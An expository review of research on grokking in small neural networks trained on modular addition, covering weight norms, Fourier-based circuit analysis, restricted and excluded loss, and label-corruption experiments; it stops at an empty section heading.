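# How network complexity changes during grokking, and whether its fall explains the shift from memorizing to computing

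## What grokking is and what falling complexity might mean

Grokking is when a neural network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. At first the network answers its training examples correctly but does little better than chance on anything else. If training continues, accuracy on unseen examples can climb to nearly 100% thousands of steps later. Most experiments use very small networks and arithmetic tasks, because a run fits on a single graphics card and the experimenter knows the right answer to every possible input.

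A network can produce correct training answers using a table or an algorithm. The table, also called the memorizing circuit, reproduces the training answers but doesn't give right answers on unseen inputs. The algorithm, or generalizing circuit, computes the answer for every input. A long table takes much more information to write down than a rule for addition, so a network should become simpler when it replaces its table with an algorithm. Several measures of complexity do fall at about that time, but researchers disagree about what the fall means. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, suggest that a transition in complexity is "the central mechanism driving the grokking phenomenon". Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, conclude that compression is "a signature of grokking rather than its cause".

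### Modular addition as a learning task

Modular addition adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number p, as a clock does with 12. With p = 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. The inputs a and b each run from 0 to p − 1, so the task is a table of p × p answers. Experimenters train the network on a random sample of the pairs, often 20% to 50% of them, and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 is next to 6.

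For each pair the network puts out p numbers called logits, one per candidate answer, and its prediction is the candidate with the largest logit. The cross-entropy loss converts the logits into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer:

loss = −log( exp(o\*) / Σ exp(o_y) )

Here o\* is the logit of the right answer, and the sum runs over all p candidates. This loss never quite reaches zero. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that once every training answer is right, larger logits still lower the loss, and that larger weights are the usual way to get them.

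Weight decay has the opposite effect, shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. Most grokking experiments apply it through AdamW, an optimizer that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. Its predecessor, Adam, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. If the loss included a penalty on large weights, Adam would adjust the penalty's effect in the same way. AdamW keeps the shrinking separate from the loss-gradient step, so all weights shrink by the same factor. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which are common settings in this field, that factor is 0.999 per step. Mehendale and Chopra calculate that decay alone would shrink the initial weights to 2% of their original size after 4,000 steps.

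The memorization step is the first training step at which training accuracy reaches about 99%. The grokking onset is the first step at which test accuracy passes a set threshold, usually 90% or 95%.

### What the first experiments found

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in missing entries in tables for a range of operations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took nearly a million steps to do the same, with very little sign of generalization before step 100,000.

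Power and colleagues used Adam with no weight decay in that run to stress how late generalization can begin. The network could therefore generalize without weight decay, though weight decay helped a great deal. On the composition of permutations of five objects, it more than halved the training data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. Decay toward the network's initial weights also helped, but not quite as much as decay toward zero. They took this to mean that weight decay helps partly, but not only, because small weights suit such tasks.

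Training on less data also delayed generalization. With 25% to 30% of the permutation table in the training set, removing one more percent raised the median time to generalization by 40% to 50% but hardly changed the time needed to fit the training set. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorized the training examples but never generalized within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

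Later in 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok* and linked it to the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 and found that it adds by rotating around a circle. In their setup, grokking did not occur without regularization. The importance of weight decay evidently differs between setups, so a claim about its role needs to include the architecture, loss and optimizer.

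### Lazy and rich training

A network can fit its data without changing much inside. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training: the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights w₀,

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

In lazy training, the gradients ∇f(w₀, x) act as fixed features, set by the random initialization, and training only changes how they are combined. In rich training, the features change too, so the network's internal representation of the inputs changes. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant α makes training lazy, because tiny changes to the weights are then enough to reach the targets. Large initial weights can have the same effect.

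Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that grokking is a shift from lazy to rich training. On their account, a lazy network memorizes by fitting the training pairs with random features, which don't suit the task, so it gets other pairs wrong until better features form. Their main evidence is that the output scale α controls the delay. On the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, a scale of 0.15 eliminated the delay and larger scales lengthened it. They also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm rose.

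This leaves open what moves a network out of the lazy regime once it has fitted everything. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, give an answer for networks with squared loss and weight decay. Decay keeps the fit from ever being complete. In each direction of the output, the share of the target that remains as error is

Dλ / (Λ + Dλ),

where λ is the (normalized) strength of the decay, Λ measures how strongly that output direction responds to changes in the weights, and D is 2 for a network with one hidden layer and no biases. A direction with Λ = 198λ keeps an error of 1%, and one with Λ = 2λ keeps half. The leftover error is proportionally largest where the present features are weakest, and it goes on reshaping them. The theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay), which Pracher and colleagues confirmed on a grid of 84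 × 90 settings.

They also note that linear models show the same dependence, even though these models have no features to rebuild. A delay of the predicted length is therefore weak evidence that feature learning took place. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) illustrates a similar warning with a solvable model that has one informative input and many irrelevant ones. The model groks without weight decay, strong weight decay can stop it from reaching the target accuracy, and different mechanisms produce similar learning curves. The transition from lazy to rich learning can also be gradual. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) finds that representations keep changing throughout training, while the part of the network that uses them stays biased toward the training set until they are rich enough.

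### How large the table is

For p = 113 there are 113² = 12,769 pairs. Specifying one of 113 equally likely answers takes log₂(113) ≈ 6.82 bits. If the writer and reader agree on the order of the pairs, the writer needs to record only the answers.

| Description | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Program `(a+b)%113` | 9 characters | 9 bytes |
| Training answers, 20% of pairs | 2,554 × 6.82 bits | 2.2 kB |
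| All answers | 12,769 × 6.82 bits | 10.9 kB |
| Raw weights of a one-layer transformer | about 226,000 × 32 bits | 904 kB |

DeMoss and colleagues use the same 20% share for addition. They observe that a lookup table takes exactly as many bits as the answers it replaces, so a network that only memorizes has compressed nothing. The program is about 240 times shorter than the training answers. It needs an interpreter, but the interpreter's size is fixed, and a larger p adds at most a few digits to the program while the table grows faster than p². Some descriptions fall between the two in length. For example, someone who knew only that a + b = b + a could halve the full table to about 5.5 kB without knowing how to add. A fall in complexity can therefore reflect a partial regularity, so its size matters as much as its direction.

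The dimensions that Nanda and colleagues give imply about 131,000 weights in the two matrices of the feed-forward block, 66,000 in attention and 29,000 in the input and output embeddings. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these weights take up roughly 400 times as much space as the training answers, and that size stays the same throughout training, whatever the network has learned. Most of the stored bits are left over from random initialization and training noise, and a usable measure of complexity has to discard them. One attempt at such a measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write down a model, or a model together with the data it leaves unexplained.

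*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses training on random labels to estimate a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter for the networks it studies. At that rate, 226,000 weights would hold about 22 kB, ten times the size of the training answers and twice that of the full table. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-family language models, which would raise the total to about 100 kB. It also reports that language models memorize until their capacity is full, and that grokking begins at this point. That explanation is hard to apply to modular addition. Capacity figures from other architectures are only a rough guide, but by these estimates the training answers would fill a tenth of the network's capacity or less, so a lack of room is unlikely to be why it stops relying on memorized answers.

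### Tracking, causing and accompanying

Most arguments about complexity and grokking conflate two quantities, state and pressure. The state is the network's complexity at a given moment, such as its weight norm at step 5,000. The pressure is a training force that pushes complexity down, such as weight decay. The state can rise despite the pressure, as it typically does during memorization, when reducing the loss increases the norm faster than weight decay shrinks it. Increasing weight decay changes the pressure immediately but the state only gradually, and it also alters how errors feed back into the features. If grokking then starts earlier, the change cannot be attributed to a lower norm. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by rescaling the weights after every step, which holds the norm at a chosen value while the optimizer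 keeps running.

Given that distinction, we can interpret a fall in complexity in three ways, each of which could be wrong.

A complexity measure tracks the shift from memorizing to computing if it falls whenever a network changes algorithm and stays level in runs that only memorize. A single run that groks without a fall would refute this, as would a run that memorizes, never groks and shows an equally large fall. Each measure has to be tested separately. The weight norm has already failed as a general rule, because it rose in the grokking run of Kumar and colleagues, but that result doesn't rule out effective rank or compressed size. The test also needs a good negative control, meaning a run that memorizes but never generalizes, measured in the same way as a run that groks. DeMoss and colleagues compare regularized networks, whose complexity rises and then falls, with unregularized ones,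 which stay complex and never generalize. Regularization can compress a network by itself, so the difference in complexity may not be due to grokking. A better control would memorize under the same weight decay and still fail to grok. Mehendale and Chopra had one such transformer among their first 15, and added six with weaker decay.

Complexity causes the shift if changing it, or changing the pressure on it, changes whether or when the algorithm takes over. Establishing this requires an intervention, and a control that shares the intervention's side effects, because observing an unmodified run can't show causation even if complexity falls just as the network generalizes. The claim fails if a network forced to be simpler groks no sooner and no more reliably than its control. "Whether" and "when" need separate answers, because an intervention may greatly lengthen the delay without ever preventing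 generalization. Evidence that pressure toward low complexity causes grokking also doesn't show that low complexity itself does. If Pracher and colleagues are right, weight decay brings on the algorithm through the error it leaves behind, and it could shrink the network only as a by-product. In that case, weight decay would cause grokking without low complexity being a cause.

Falling complexity accompanies the shift without causing it if a third factor drives both, or if complexity can fall only after the algorithm forms. The obvious candidate for a third factor is the transition from lazy to rich training, because rebuilding the features could both produce the algorithm and concentrate the weights in fewer directions. In the second case, the algorithm makes the memorized table redundant, and weight decay then removes weights that no longer lower the loss. The view that complexity only accompanies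 the shift fails if complexity drops before the algorithm begins to form, or if changing complexity alone, while keeping the features' rate of change equal, still changes when the shift begins.

Test accuracy is a poor guide to whether complexity falls before or after the network forms a generalizing algorithm. Nanda and colleagues found that the algorithm forms well before test accuracy jumps, and that the jump comes while weight decay is removing the memorized components. A complexity measure that falls just before the jump may therefore still be falling after the algorithm is in place.

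## Checking whether a network holds a table or an algorithm

Test accuracy can stay near chance while an algorithm is already contributing to the logits, as long as the table adds larger, irregular amounts to the wrong answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes grokking this way, with noise from the memorized solution holding back the general one until the two become comparable in strength. A network that answers every unseen pair correctly may also still keep a table for its training pairs. Because test accuracy can't distinguish the table from the algorithm, an experimenter needs a description of the algorithm detailed enough to remove it from the network, or to keep it and remove everything else.

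### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues gave that description for modular addition. The numbers 0 to p − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because a full turn leads back to the same point, the resulting angle gives the remainder after division by p. The sequence of numbers can also go around the circle k times before it returns to 0. This k is the frequency, and the angle between consecutive numbers is w = 2πk/p.

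The transformer adds in four steps:

1. The embedding, the matrix that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, converts a and b to cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for a few frequencies.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers multiply these values and combine the products:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights produce a score for each candidate answer c:
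   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
   For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this step needs only a weighted sum.
4. The network adds up the scores from its different frequencies. Every frequency gives its highest score to the right answer, where a + b − c is a multiple of p.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, the first step gives cos(3w) = −0.90, sin(3w) = 0.43, cos(5w) = −0.22 and sin(5w) = −0.97. The second step gives cos(8w) = 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and sin(8w) = 0.78, which is the position of the number 1 on the circle. The last two steps give these scores:

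| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbors. Adding frequency 2, which scores those neighbors low, more than quadruples the lead to 1.60. A third frequency would bring the right answer to 3 and every wrong answer to −0.5. Near-ties are much closer when p is large. For p = 113, frequency 14 scores an answer that is off by 8 at 0.998, while frequency 35 scores it at −0.990.

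The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks, with different random initial weights, used three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies varied between networks. In the main network, a sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing parts of the computation gives better evidence. The five frequencies correspond to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, in the output of the feed-forward layer. Deleting those ten directions raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing. Deleting everything except those ten halved the original loss.

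Other networks add in somewhat different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how changing the training settings can produce a "pizza" circuit instead of the "clock" described above. It also notes that fully connected networks with one hidden layer use about p/2 frequencies, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. A check designed for one variant can therefore fail to detect another.

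### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned the removal experiments into two measurements that they could repeat throughout training. Both start by splitting the logits into waves over all input pairs. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It measures how well the algorithm would do by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies. A table depends on no particular frequency, so removing five should barely affect it.

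They trained on 30% of the pairs and found three phases, which they separated at these steps:

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

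The ordinary loss curves stay almost flat for 8,000 steps while both new measurements change. Weight decay removes the table, a process the paper calls clean-up. All five networks finished memorizing at around step 1,400 but went through the later phases at different times.

Mehendale and Chopra repeated both measurements on 29 transformers that grokked addition modulo 97. Restricted loss was halfway down about 1,970 steps before the grokking onset, and excluded loss was halfway up about 1,030 steps before it. They interpret the rise in excluded loss as the removal of the table, whereas Nanda and colleagues place most of that rise in circuit formation. The two readings are compatible. Excluded loss is measured after the key frequencies are removed, so an algorithm that lies entirely within those frequencies cannot raise it by growing. The loss rises when what remains stops giving the right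 training answers. The table must then be weakening while the algorithm is still growing, so circuit formation and clean-up overlap.

Both measurements rely on key frequencies taken from the finished network, so an experimenter can compute the curves only in hindsight, and a run that never groks has no obvious set of frequencies to use. Nanda and colleagues suggest computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest value. Excluded loss did not rise in a run that never generalized, but that run had no weight decay, which makes it a weak negative control.

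Restricted loss is less reliable when a network uses many frequencies. Keeping every wave in a + b is the same as averaging the logits over all pairs with the same sum. If a pure table covers 30% of the pairs, roughly 30% of the logits in each average are highest for the right answer, and the average may be too, even though the network cannot add. The effect on the loss is much smaller when a network uses only five of the 56 frequencies. In a fully connected network that uses nearly all of them, a low restricted loss could come from the table.

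### Weights written down by hand

For a fully connected network with two layers of weights, an explicit formula gives another way to recognize the algorithm. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task without any training. Hidden unit k adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the result:

h_k = [cos(2πka/p + φ_k) + cos(2πkb/p + ψ_k)]²

The output for candidate c is the sum of all the hidden units, each multiplied by cos(2πkc/p + χ_k). The shifts φ_k and ψ_k are random, and χ_k = φ_k + ψ_k.

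Squaring does the multiplication that the transformer does in its second step. If A and B are the two waves' angles, the square contains 2cos(A)cos(B), which equals cos(A+B) + cos(A−B). Multiplying cos(A+B) by the output wave gives a term in which the three shifts cancel, leaving ½cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). These terms add up across the hidden units. Every other term keeps a random shift, so with enough units those terms mostly cancel out.

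The cancellation improves as the network gets wider. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, built this network for p = 97 and measured an accuracy of 62% with 32 hidden units, 96% with 64 and 99.97% with 128. With the more common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, a network using the same waves reached 75% with 128 units and needed 512 to reach 99.99%. A single unit adds poorly on its own, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how such single-frequency units combine into a network that adds exactly.

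Training produces nearly the same weights. Gromov trained the network with plain gradient descent, squared loss and no regularization, and it still grokked. In the trained networks, φ_k + ψ_k − χ_k clustered around zero, and more tightly with AdamW. The trained shifts also cancelled unwanted terms better than random ones did.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, explain why a unit settles on one frequency and why its shifts line up. Let u, v and m be the strengths of one frequency in a unit's weights for a, for b and for the output, written as complex numbers so that they include the shifts. For small initial weights and a complete, error-free training set, they change approximately as

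du/dt = C·m·v̄ − λu,  dv/dt = C·m·ū − λv,  dm/dt = C·u·v − λm,

where C is a constant, λ is the weight decay and the bar marks the complex conjugate. Each frequency evolves separately from the others. Each strength also grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so a small initial lead widens quickly and one frequency comes to dominate the unit. As it grows, its shifts approach Gromov's condition. If none of a unit's frequencies grows fast enough to outrun weight decay, the whole unit shrinks toward zero.

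### Traces of the algorithm in memorizing networks

Swaroop also looked for this structure in networks that could not yet add. They had 256 ReLU units and trained on 30% of the pairs with a weight decay of 1. Swaroop replaced each trained unit's weights with ideal waves that kept only the unit's dominant frequency and shifts. The input waves were square, which matches what ReLU units learn, and the output waves were cosines. At the memorization step, the real networks scored 0% on unseen pairs and their idealized versions scored 85%. Networks trained with 30% of their labels corrupted ended at 0.4%, while their idealized versions reached 95.8%. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has.

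The experiment shows that usable frequencies and shifts exist at the memorization step. It is less clear whether they amount to an algorithm, because the idealization adds much of what was missing. It gives every unit the same strength, removes the biases and turns rough weights into perfect waves. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths and biases, accuracy at the memorization step was only 37% to 63%, depending on the share of corrupted labels. Applying the procedure to random weights gave about 1% accuracy, so it does not produce an adder by itself. But even the noisiest training set had 70% correct labels, and the rule in those labels can leave traces in the weights that have little effect on the network's answers. An algorithm must work for every input, and these networks did so only later, if at all.

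A failed extraction is also hard to interpret. Networks with the tanh activation reached 99.6% test accuracy, but their idealized versions scored 0.8%. The shifts in these networks add up only to within half a turn, which is a slightly different rule from the one the procedure was built for.

### Networks that hold both

When the training labels are correct, a table and an algorithm give the same answers on the training pairs, so those answers cannot show which one the network uses. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, distinguished the two by corrupting some of the labels. For example, a network that has learned to add modulo 7 will answer 1 for 3 + 5. If that pair was labeled 4 in training and the network answers 4, it must have memorized the pair.

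Their main network had 500 hidden units and Gromov's squared activation. It learned addition modulo 97 from half of the pairs, 35% of which had random labels. Without regularization, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the corrupted training set and the correctly labeled test set, so it had learned the rule and also memorized the randomly labeled examples.

To find out where each ability sat, Doshi and colleagues measured how strongly each unit's weights concentrate on a few frequencies. Their measure is the inverse participation ratio (IPR). For a vector of weights with Fourier components ŵ_f, it is

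IPR = Σ|ŵ_f|⁴ / (Σ|ŵ_f|²)²,

and they average it over the unit's three weight vectors, one for each input and one for the output. A pure cosine scores 1/2, because its power falls equally on frequencies f and p − f. Unstructured weights score about 0.02 to 0.03 at this modulus.

The trained units formed a high-IPR group and a low-IPR group. Doshi and colleagues removed units one at a time, in order of IPR. When they removed the lowest-IPR units first, the network reproduced fewer of the corrupted labels, while test accuracy stayed high. Removing the highest-IPR units first lowered test accuracy, but the network still reproduced the corrupted labels. Each order of removal damaged one ability and spared the other, which is much stronger evidence for two separate mechanisms than the two groups alone.

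Weight decay changed the balance between them:

| Weight decay | Accuracy on corrupted training set | Test accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | near 100% | rule and exceptions both learned |
| 5 | between about 70% and 90% | near 100% | some exceptions memorized |
| 15 | about 65% | near 100% | exceptions ignored |
| 20 | chance | chance | generalizes, then loses both |

In the third case, the network gave the true sum even for training pairs with wrong labels, and its low-IPR units had almost disappeared. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had a similar effect. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output, left the low-IPR units in place but reduced their contribution. Counting these units therefore does not show how much influence the table has.

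Corrupted labels also make the loss of the table visible on an ordinary accuracy curve. In the regularized runs, the network first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both sets. Later, its training accuracy dropped abruptly to the share of labels that were correct. With clean labels, training accuracy would have stayed at 100%, and the curve would not have shown the loss. An experimenter could corrupt some labels to time the arrival of the algorithm and the loss of the table separately, and see which one coincides with a fall in complexity.

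Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 10% corrupted labels and 80% of the pairs in the training set. Without weight decay, their network memorized everything and scored 0% on the test set. A decay of 0.0001 gave nearly 100% accuracy on clean, corrupted and unseen pairs, and 0.0005 made the network forget the corrupted labels but keep the rule. At 0.001 the network failed to converge. Doshi and colleagues' network learned the rule even without decay, but they used squared loss and squared activations, whereas Wang and colleagues used cross-entropy and GELU, a smoother activation. Wang and colleagues also found that the units with the most concentrated frequencies grew almost entirely because of the clean examples, which supports the division of labor that the pruning revealed.

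That division may not hold in larger networks or on other tasks. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained transformer language models on reasoning tasks with some wrong labels. After the models had memorized the wrong labels perfectly, their internal states still contained the correct answers. The circuits for memorization and general reasoning overlapped heavily, and disturbing the reasoning circuits substantially affected memorization too. In such a model, the memorized exceptions seem to be small adjustments to the algorithm's result. Pruning could not remove either the exceptions or the algorithm alone, and a measure of total complexity could not show how many bits belong to each.

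### Fourier concentration as a false alarm

IPR is easy to compute, needs no test labels, and rises before grokking begins, so it looks like a good early warning that an algorithm is forming. Mehendale and Chopra tested this with an alarm that went off when IPR rose three standard deviations above its average early in training.

In their fully connected networks, the alarm went off early in all 15 runs that grokked, but it also went off in all five networks trained on random labels, where there was no rule to learn. Whether the initial baseline period lasted 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 steps, the alarm went off as soon as it ended in at least 14 of the 15 grokking runs. IPR rose throughout training, so the choice of baseline period determined the apparent warning time.

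The result was similar for transformers, where Mehendale and Chopra measured the embedding. With the two shorter baselines, the alarm preceded the onset in all 14 runs that grokked, but it also sounded in all seven that memorized and never grokked. Those seven ended with test accuracies between 2% and 13%, against a chance level of 1%, so some may have begun to learn an algorithm. That can't explain the false alarms in the random-label networks. Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measure, baseline and threshold on the fully connected networks, and only one, based on the size of the gradient, gave an early warning in every run and no false alarms. Because they tried so many, they treat this result as exploratory.

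These findings are consistent with the pruning experiment. Doshi and colleagues compared units within a trained network and confirmed their roles by removing them. Mehendale and Chopra found that a rise in the average does not predict grokking. The average can rise because units drift toward a few frequencies, even if the input and output frequencies don't match or the shifts don't add up. Mehendale and Chopra's version of the measure uses only the weights for a, so it could not detect either condition.

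A lack of concentration in a few frequencies can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues trained some transformers with dropout instead of weight decay. At a dropout rate of 0.5, these networks passed 99.95% test accuracy and their embeddings were not sparse in frequency, yet cosines in a + b − c accounted for 86% to 89% of the variance in their logits. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, fine-tuned a transformer with about 12,000 parameters on arithmetic with moduli up to 10 and found no circle in the embeddings of networks that generalized. Their outputs were more periodic than those of networks that only memorized, but Ootani calls this partly a matter of definition, because the correct answers to modular addition are periodic whatever mechanism produces them.

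## Measuring weight norm across training

Restricted loss and pruning by frequency only work on tasks whose algorithm the experimenter already knows. The weight norm requires nothing but the weights, so an experimenter can record it on any task. For a network with N weights, it is

‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

Truong and colleagues compute the weight norm over the three weight matrices of a small fully connected network, leaving out the biases, to which they do not apply weight decay. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, divide the norm by √N to get the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which is roughly the size of a typical weight.

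The norm is easiest to interpret when plotted alongside training and test accuracy, with training steps on a logarithmic axis. In the runs of Truong and colleagues, the norm peaks near step 340, while grokking begins around step 4,000 in a typical setting. A linear axis would compress the norm's early rise into the left edge of the plot, and measuring only every 2,000 steps would miss it.

### The usual rise and fall

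For gradient descent with small steps, the norm changes as

d‖w‖²/dt = −2 w·∇L − 2λ‖w‖²,

where L is the training loss and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The first term is positive whenever stretching all the weights by the same factor would lower the loss. This is typical of memorization, when the network is still building up the logits for its training answers. The second term always shrinks the norm, and it dominates once the loss and its gradient are small. The fall ends when the two terms balance, because shrinking the weights any further would bring the training error back.

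If λ is too large, decay dominates training from the start. Manir and Rupa trained a four-layer network by gradient descent with momentum. It grokked fastest at a decay of 0.001 and could not memorize at 0.002.

Truong and colleagues found that the weight norm rose and then fell on modular addition, as expected, and that grokking began during the fall, when the norm was about 55. Weight decay alone would have removed almost all of each weight by then, so gradient steps must have been replacing most of what decay removed. The decline in the norm reflects a slow shift in the balance between the two.

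Manir and Rupa recorded no initial rise. In all six of their configurations, the norm fell from the first measurement and leveled off at a low value. They measured only every 2,000 steps, so they may have missed a brief rise, but the starting weights could also explain why none appeared. Their width-512 fully connected networks begin at an RMS norm of 0.209, the value PyTorch's default settings would give, with a variance of 1 for the embedding and far smaller weights elsewhere. The embedding would then hold about 4% of the weights but supply almost 99% of the squared norm. A shrinking embedding could easily hide growth in every other layer, so it is safer to plot the norm of each matrix as well as the total.

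### Why the norm falls after memorization

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates the fall with a model that has only two weights. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any pair of weights that sums to 2 fits this example, but only (1, 1) adds correctly in general. Starting from (−1, 1), training goes through these stages:

| Stage | Weights | Norm | Training error | Test error |
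|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | 4 | 4 |
| Memorized | (0, 2) | 2.00 | 0 | 2 |
| Generalized | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

The errors are squared errors, and the test inputs come from a standard normal distribution. The last row is approximate because weight decay keeps the weights slightly below 1.

Fitting the example moves both weights in the same direction by the same amount, so it can change their sum but not their difference, D = w₂ − w₁, which starts at 2. Only weight decay reduces the difference, which shrinks slowly as D = 2e^(−2λt). At λ = 0.01, the sum reaches its target about 200 times as fast as the difference disappears, which produces the delay. While the weights sum to 2, the test error is D²/2 and the squared norm is 2 + D²/2, so both fall by the same amount. But the norm alone cannot identify the solution, because it is the same at the end as at the start, when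 the model gets even its training example wrong.

Musat proves a general version for smooth networks with squared loss, in the limit of very small learning steps and very weak decay. Training never increases L + λ‖w‖², so if a network starts at zero loss with weights w₀, its loss never exceeds λ‖w₀‖². With weak decay, the network must therefore stay close to the set of zero-loss solutions. Near that set, the gradient of the loss is almost at a right angle to it, so the loss pulls the weights back onto the set but can't move them along it. Decay moves them along the set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. In small ReLU networks learning modular addition, Musat compared the weight updates with this predicted direction and found the closest match during grokking.

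Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a similar result for a wider class of losses, with the slow phase beginning after a time of about 1/λ. They exclude classification tasks, such as modular addition with cross-entropy loss, in which the network can separate the training classes perfectly, because its weights would grow forever without decay. AdamW doesn't fit the theory either, because it adjusts step sizes, so a tiny gradient doesn't always produce a tiny step. The theorems therefore explain the fall in norm for squared loss and plain gradient descent, but most published norm curves come from training with cross-entropy and AdamW.

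### Why a low norm could help

Minimizing the norm improves test accuracy only if the right rule has a low norm. If the rule behind the example had been y = 2x₂, the memorized weights (0, 2) would have been correct, and weight decay would have moved the model away from them. Boursier and colleagues give the same caveat for their theorem, which makes no statistical assumptions and does not imply any gain on the test set.

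*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect a gain on modular addition. It compares two ways of learning the task from n of the p² pairs. One is a kernel method, whose features are fixed before any data is used, much as a lazy network keeps the features of its random initialization. The other is a two-layer network with squared activations and small weights.

The limit on kernel methods comes from a symmetry. The network receives each number as an unrelated symbol and starts with random weights, so relabeling the numbers makes the task no easier or harder. A kernel method's features are fixed in advance, so they would have to suit every relabeled addition table equally well. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a kernel method with this symmetry needs to train on a constant fraction of all p² pairs, however large p is. With fewer, its expected squared error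 is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero.

Their guarantee for networks with small weights depends on the margin, the gap between the output for the right answer and the highest output for a wrong one. Larger weights raise the margin automatically, so they compare networks after scaling the largest weight to 1. A network that fits its training data with close to the best possible margin on this scale has a test error rate of at most about

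√(p^(5/3) / n),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. It therefore needs on the order of p^(5/3) examples, a share of p^(−1/3). Ignoring the constants, that share is 21% for p = 113 and 10% for p = 1,000. The unknown constants make these figures useless as thresholds, but the required share shrinks as p grows, which it cannot do for the kernel methods.

The two bounds also apply to different kinds of error. The kernel bound is on squared error, and a model can have a large squared error while still giving the right answer its highest output. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a matching bound on the kernel methods' error rate as an open problem.

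The larger difficulty in reading a norm curve is that this guarantee concerns the largest single weight, while the curve shows the square root of the summed squared weights. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose we replace every hidden unit in this network with eight copies whose weights are half as large. Each copy contributes (1/2)³ = 1/8 of the original unit's output, so the network computes exactly the same function. Its largest weight has halved, but its norm has risen by 41%.

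AdamW limits the size of the largest weight. At each step, Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η or less, and decay with coefficient λ removes ηλ|w|, so growth stops at about |w| = 1/λ. Mohamadi and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Xie and Li that full-batch AdamW, if it converges, ends at a stationary point of the loss under the constraint that no weight exceeds 1/λ in absolute value. An experimenter would need to plot the largest weight and the scaled margin along with the usual norm to test whether AdamW networks generalize for the reason the theory gives.

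### Norms at the grokking onset

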